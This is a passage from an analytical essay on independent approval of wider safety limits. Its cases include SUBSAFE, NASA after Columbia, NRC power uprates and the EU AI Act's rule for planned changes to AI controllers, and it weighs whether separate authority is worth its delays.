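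One of the board's models was the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Its programme managers may choose only among options that a separate technical authority has found acceptable. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which the programme had not certified. This is the best safety record available for separate authority, but the Navy also tightened its design rules, inspections and record-keeping, so the improvement cannot be credited to separate control of waivers alone.

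In late 2004, NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. He issued "warrants" that gave named engineers authority over particular systems or disciplines. Within about two years, the agency replaced the warrants with a system based in the engineering and safety organisations of its centres. The technical authorities in this system are outside the programme's chain of command, and a disagreement can go up to NASA's administrator.

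In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that a delay would squeeze the remaining flights into less time before the shuttle's retirement. Neither official appealed, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely.

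The new system worked in one respect, because the objection reached the top of NASA under two people's names. In 1986, the head of space flight had not known that a launch constraint existed. But NASA had adopted a strong right to object instead of a veto. The person who made the decision was responsible for the schedule and used it as a reason, which the board had wanted to prevent.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after the Columbia disaster and returned safely each time. Two of the 113 flights up to then had ended in disaster, a rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about 68%, so the later record is weak evidence that the reform reduced the risk.

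### Nuclear reactors: a higher limit from a better meter

At American reactors, for example, a company that gained from a wider limit proposed it, a separate authority approved it, and the source of the margin could be traced.

A reactor's licence caps the heat it may produce. Operators calculate that heat largely from the flow and temperature of the water fed to the boilers, and the flow measurement is the main source of error. If the meter reads too low, the reactor produces more heat than the operators think. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore used to require companies to analyse a loss of cooling as if the reactor were running at 102% of its licensed power. In 2000, it changed this rule (Appendix K of its reactor regulations) to accept an allowance below 2% from companies that could demonstrate a smaller error.

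Suppose a reactor is licensed to produce 3,000 MW of heat. Under the old rule, the company had to show that the emergency cooling would cope at 3,060 MW, 2% above the licensed power. The company then installs an ultrasonic flow meter, which reduces the error in the calculated power to 0.3%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for measurement error | 2% | 0.3% |
| Power in the safety analysis | 3,060 MW | 3,060 MW |
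| Licensed power | 3,000 MW | 3,060 ÷ 1.003 = 3,051 MW |

The licensed power rises by 1.7%, and the safety analysis stays the same. Assuming a third of the heat becomes electricity that sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, the increase is worth about $5.9 million a year.

This resembles the furnace whose better controller let its average temperature rise from 555 to 559 °C under an unchanged limit. The company must apply to change its licence, and the NRC's engineers review the evidence that the error is smaller, which can include laboratory tests of the meter in a copy of the plant's piping. Years without an accident at the old power would not substitute for this evidence. The company must also explain what it will do when the new meter is out of service, which usually means returning to the lower power after a set time.

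One objection is that the 2% may also have covered errors unrelated to the meter, so a company that uses it up would lose that unintended protection. The NRC replied that the required analysis contained plenty of other cautious assumptions.

The new limit also depends much more on the meter than the old one did. Suppose the true power is 1% higher than the displayed power. At the old limit, the reactor would produce 3,030 MW, well within the analysis. At the new one, it would produce about 3,081 MW, 21 MW beyond it. A similar error occurred at the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. In 2003, their operator found that reactors there had exceeded their licensed power because it had been correcting its older meters with readings from one type of ultrasonic meter. The NRC later suspended its general approval of that design.

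### Europe's rule for changes planned in advance

Unlike Google's 2018 announcement, the European Union's AI Act makes planned changes depend on a written description. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it.

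A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documents do not count as substantial.

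Suppose a provider documents that its cooling controller may raise its air-temperature limit from 25 to 27 °C in one-degree steps, each after a passed failure test. Raising the limit to 26 °C after such a test would be a planned change, but raising it to 28 °C would not, and would require a new assessment if it affected compliance.

The protection is weaker than it looks. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, so the company that sells the savings also judges whether the plan is safe. A customer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, which should discourage casual changes, but the customer is the first to judge whether its change is substantial.

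The other reason is that many optimizers may fall outside the rule. The Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A controller that only saves energy does not obviously belong with these, although the Act's definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property. A petrol refinery is not clearly on the Act's list of critical infrastructure.

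These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and the later date is for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

### Testing the argument for separate authority

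The Columbia board's argument depends on three premises: that people who gain from a wider limit judge it less well, that an independent person can understand the process well enough to judge it instead, and that waiting for this person does less harm than the mistakes it prevents would.

The cases support the first premise only in part. Torrance's managers kept the unit in standby partly to resume production sooner. But operators at Slovnaft usually narrowed their limits, and the staff at Taum Sauk kept the water two feet lower when they feared an overflow. Operators rarely profit from a wider limit. Their managers are responsible for output, so if anyone should lose the power to approve wider limits, it is the manager with a production target. This differs from the usual division between the control room and the engineering office.

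An independent reviewer who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for output also has a strong incentive to refuse changes. American line owners kept their ratings too low for much the same reason. Refusing to widen an overly strict limit costs the plant money every year, but nobody investigates the loss. A company could reduce this bias by requiring written reasons for refusals as well as approvals.

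The second premise depends on where the independent person works and who supplies the information. Clarke recalls that before the 1998 explosion at Exxon's gas plant in Longford, Australia, the company had moved its engineers to a head office about 200 km away. The official inquiry named their absence as a key contributor. He also describes refineries where a distant purchasing department approves a new type of crude oil without asking the inspection engineers whether it will corrode the pipes. That department was distant but not impartial, since it presumably wanted cheap crude.

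In 1985, lower levels of NASA cut the evidence on cold weather from the briefing for top-level reviewers. An independent authority that depends on the programme for its data can check only the programme's calculations, not whether evidence is missing. The Columbia board therefore wanted the authority to own the hazard reports and analyse trends itself.

We can test the third premise on the furnace. Raising the limit from 565 to 570 °C gains $238,000 a year after expected losses if each 5 °C step doubles the risk of failure, but loses $162,000 a year if each step triples it. If the two cases are equally likely, approving the change at once gains an average of $38,000 a year. A reviewer who could tell which case was true would approve the change only if each step doubles the risk, which raises the average gain to $119,000 a year. A four-week review delays the gain once, which costs at most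 about $18,000.

Waiting four weeks for a review does little harm when the change is a lasting one, but the review is useful only if the reviewer can tell the cases apart.

The answer is different for quick decisions during an upset. An operator with a failing pump may have only minutes to act, and the alternative to a bypass may be an emergency shutdown with its own dangers, as ExxonMobil feared at Torrance. A distant authority can't judge such a case in time unless someone has written down the conditions for a bypass beforehand.

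Tightening a limit should require less permission than widening it. But a cautious action can still do harm, as it did at Torrance when the supervisor cut the steam to protect the workers at the joint.

### The operators' reply

People who run plants object that a distant approver is slow and knows less than they do. Clarke, who favours strict control, largely agrees that slow approval is a problem. He warns that if the procedure is too hard, people find workarounds, and undocumented changes spread through the plant. In his example, the plant manager must sign a paper form, and staff working at night or at a weekend may avoid the system altogether because they fear a reprimand when the manager returns.

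Some companies make this worse by demanding a full hazard study for every change. Clarke has seen this produce huge backlogs, while small changes pass without scrutiny. Other clients had hundreds or thousands of open change requests, many of which nobody intended to carry out. An approver with that many requests cannot give much thought to a 5 °C change to a furnace limit.

Clarke recommends matching the level of approval to the change. A refinery manager should sign some changes but not all, and at night a named person should be able to approve an emergency change, which then goes through the normal process within a set period, usually 24 hours. This answers the complaint about speed fairly well. It does less to address the problem of knowledge, so the review team also needs people from operations and maintenance, as Clarke recommends.

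The evidence on both sides is thin. Clarke reports experience but gives no counts. An insurer pays for accidents but earns nothing from output, so it has the same bias as any independent reviewer. The alarm and interlock standards set out good practice but don't show how often plants follow it. No public study appears to compare plants where production managers approve wider limits with similar plants where someone else does.

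Plants could collect much of the data such a study would need. Clarke suggests counting emergency changes, temporary changes past their end date and requests still open at each stage. Plants could also count the bypasses in force and how often reviewers refused a request, which would show whether reviews ever stop a change. California's grid operator must publish a monthly report on how far it adjusted its limits, but OSHA's standard doesn't require refineries to publish such a report.
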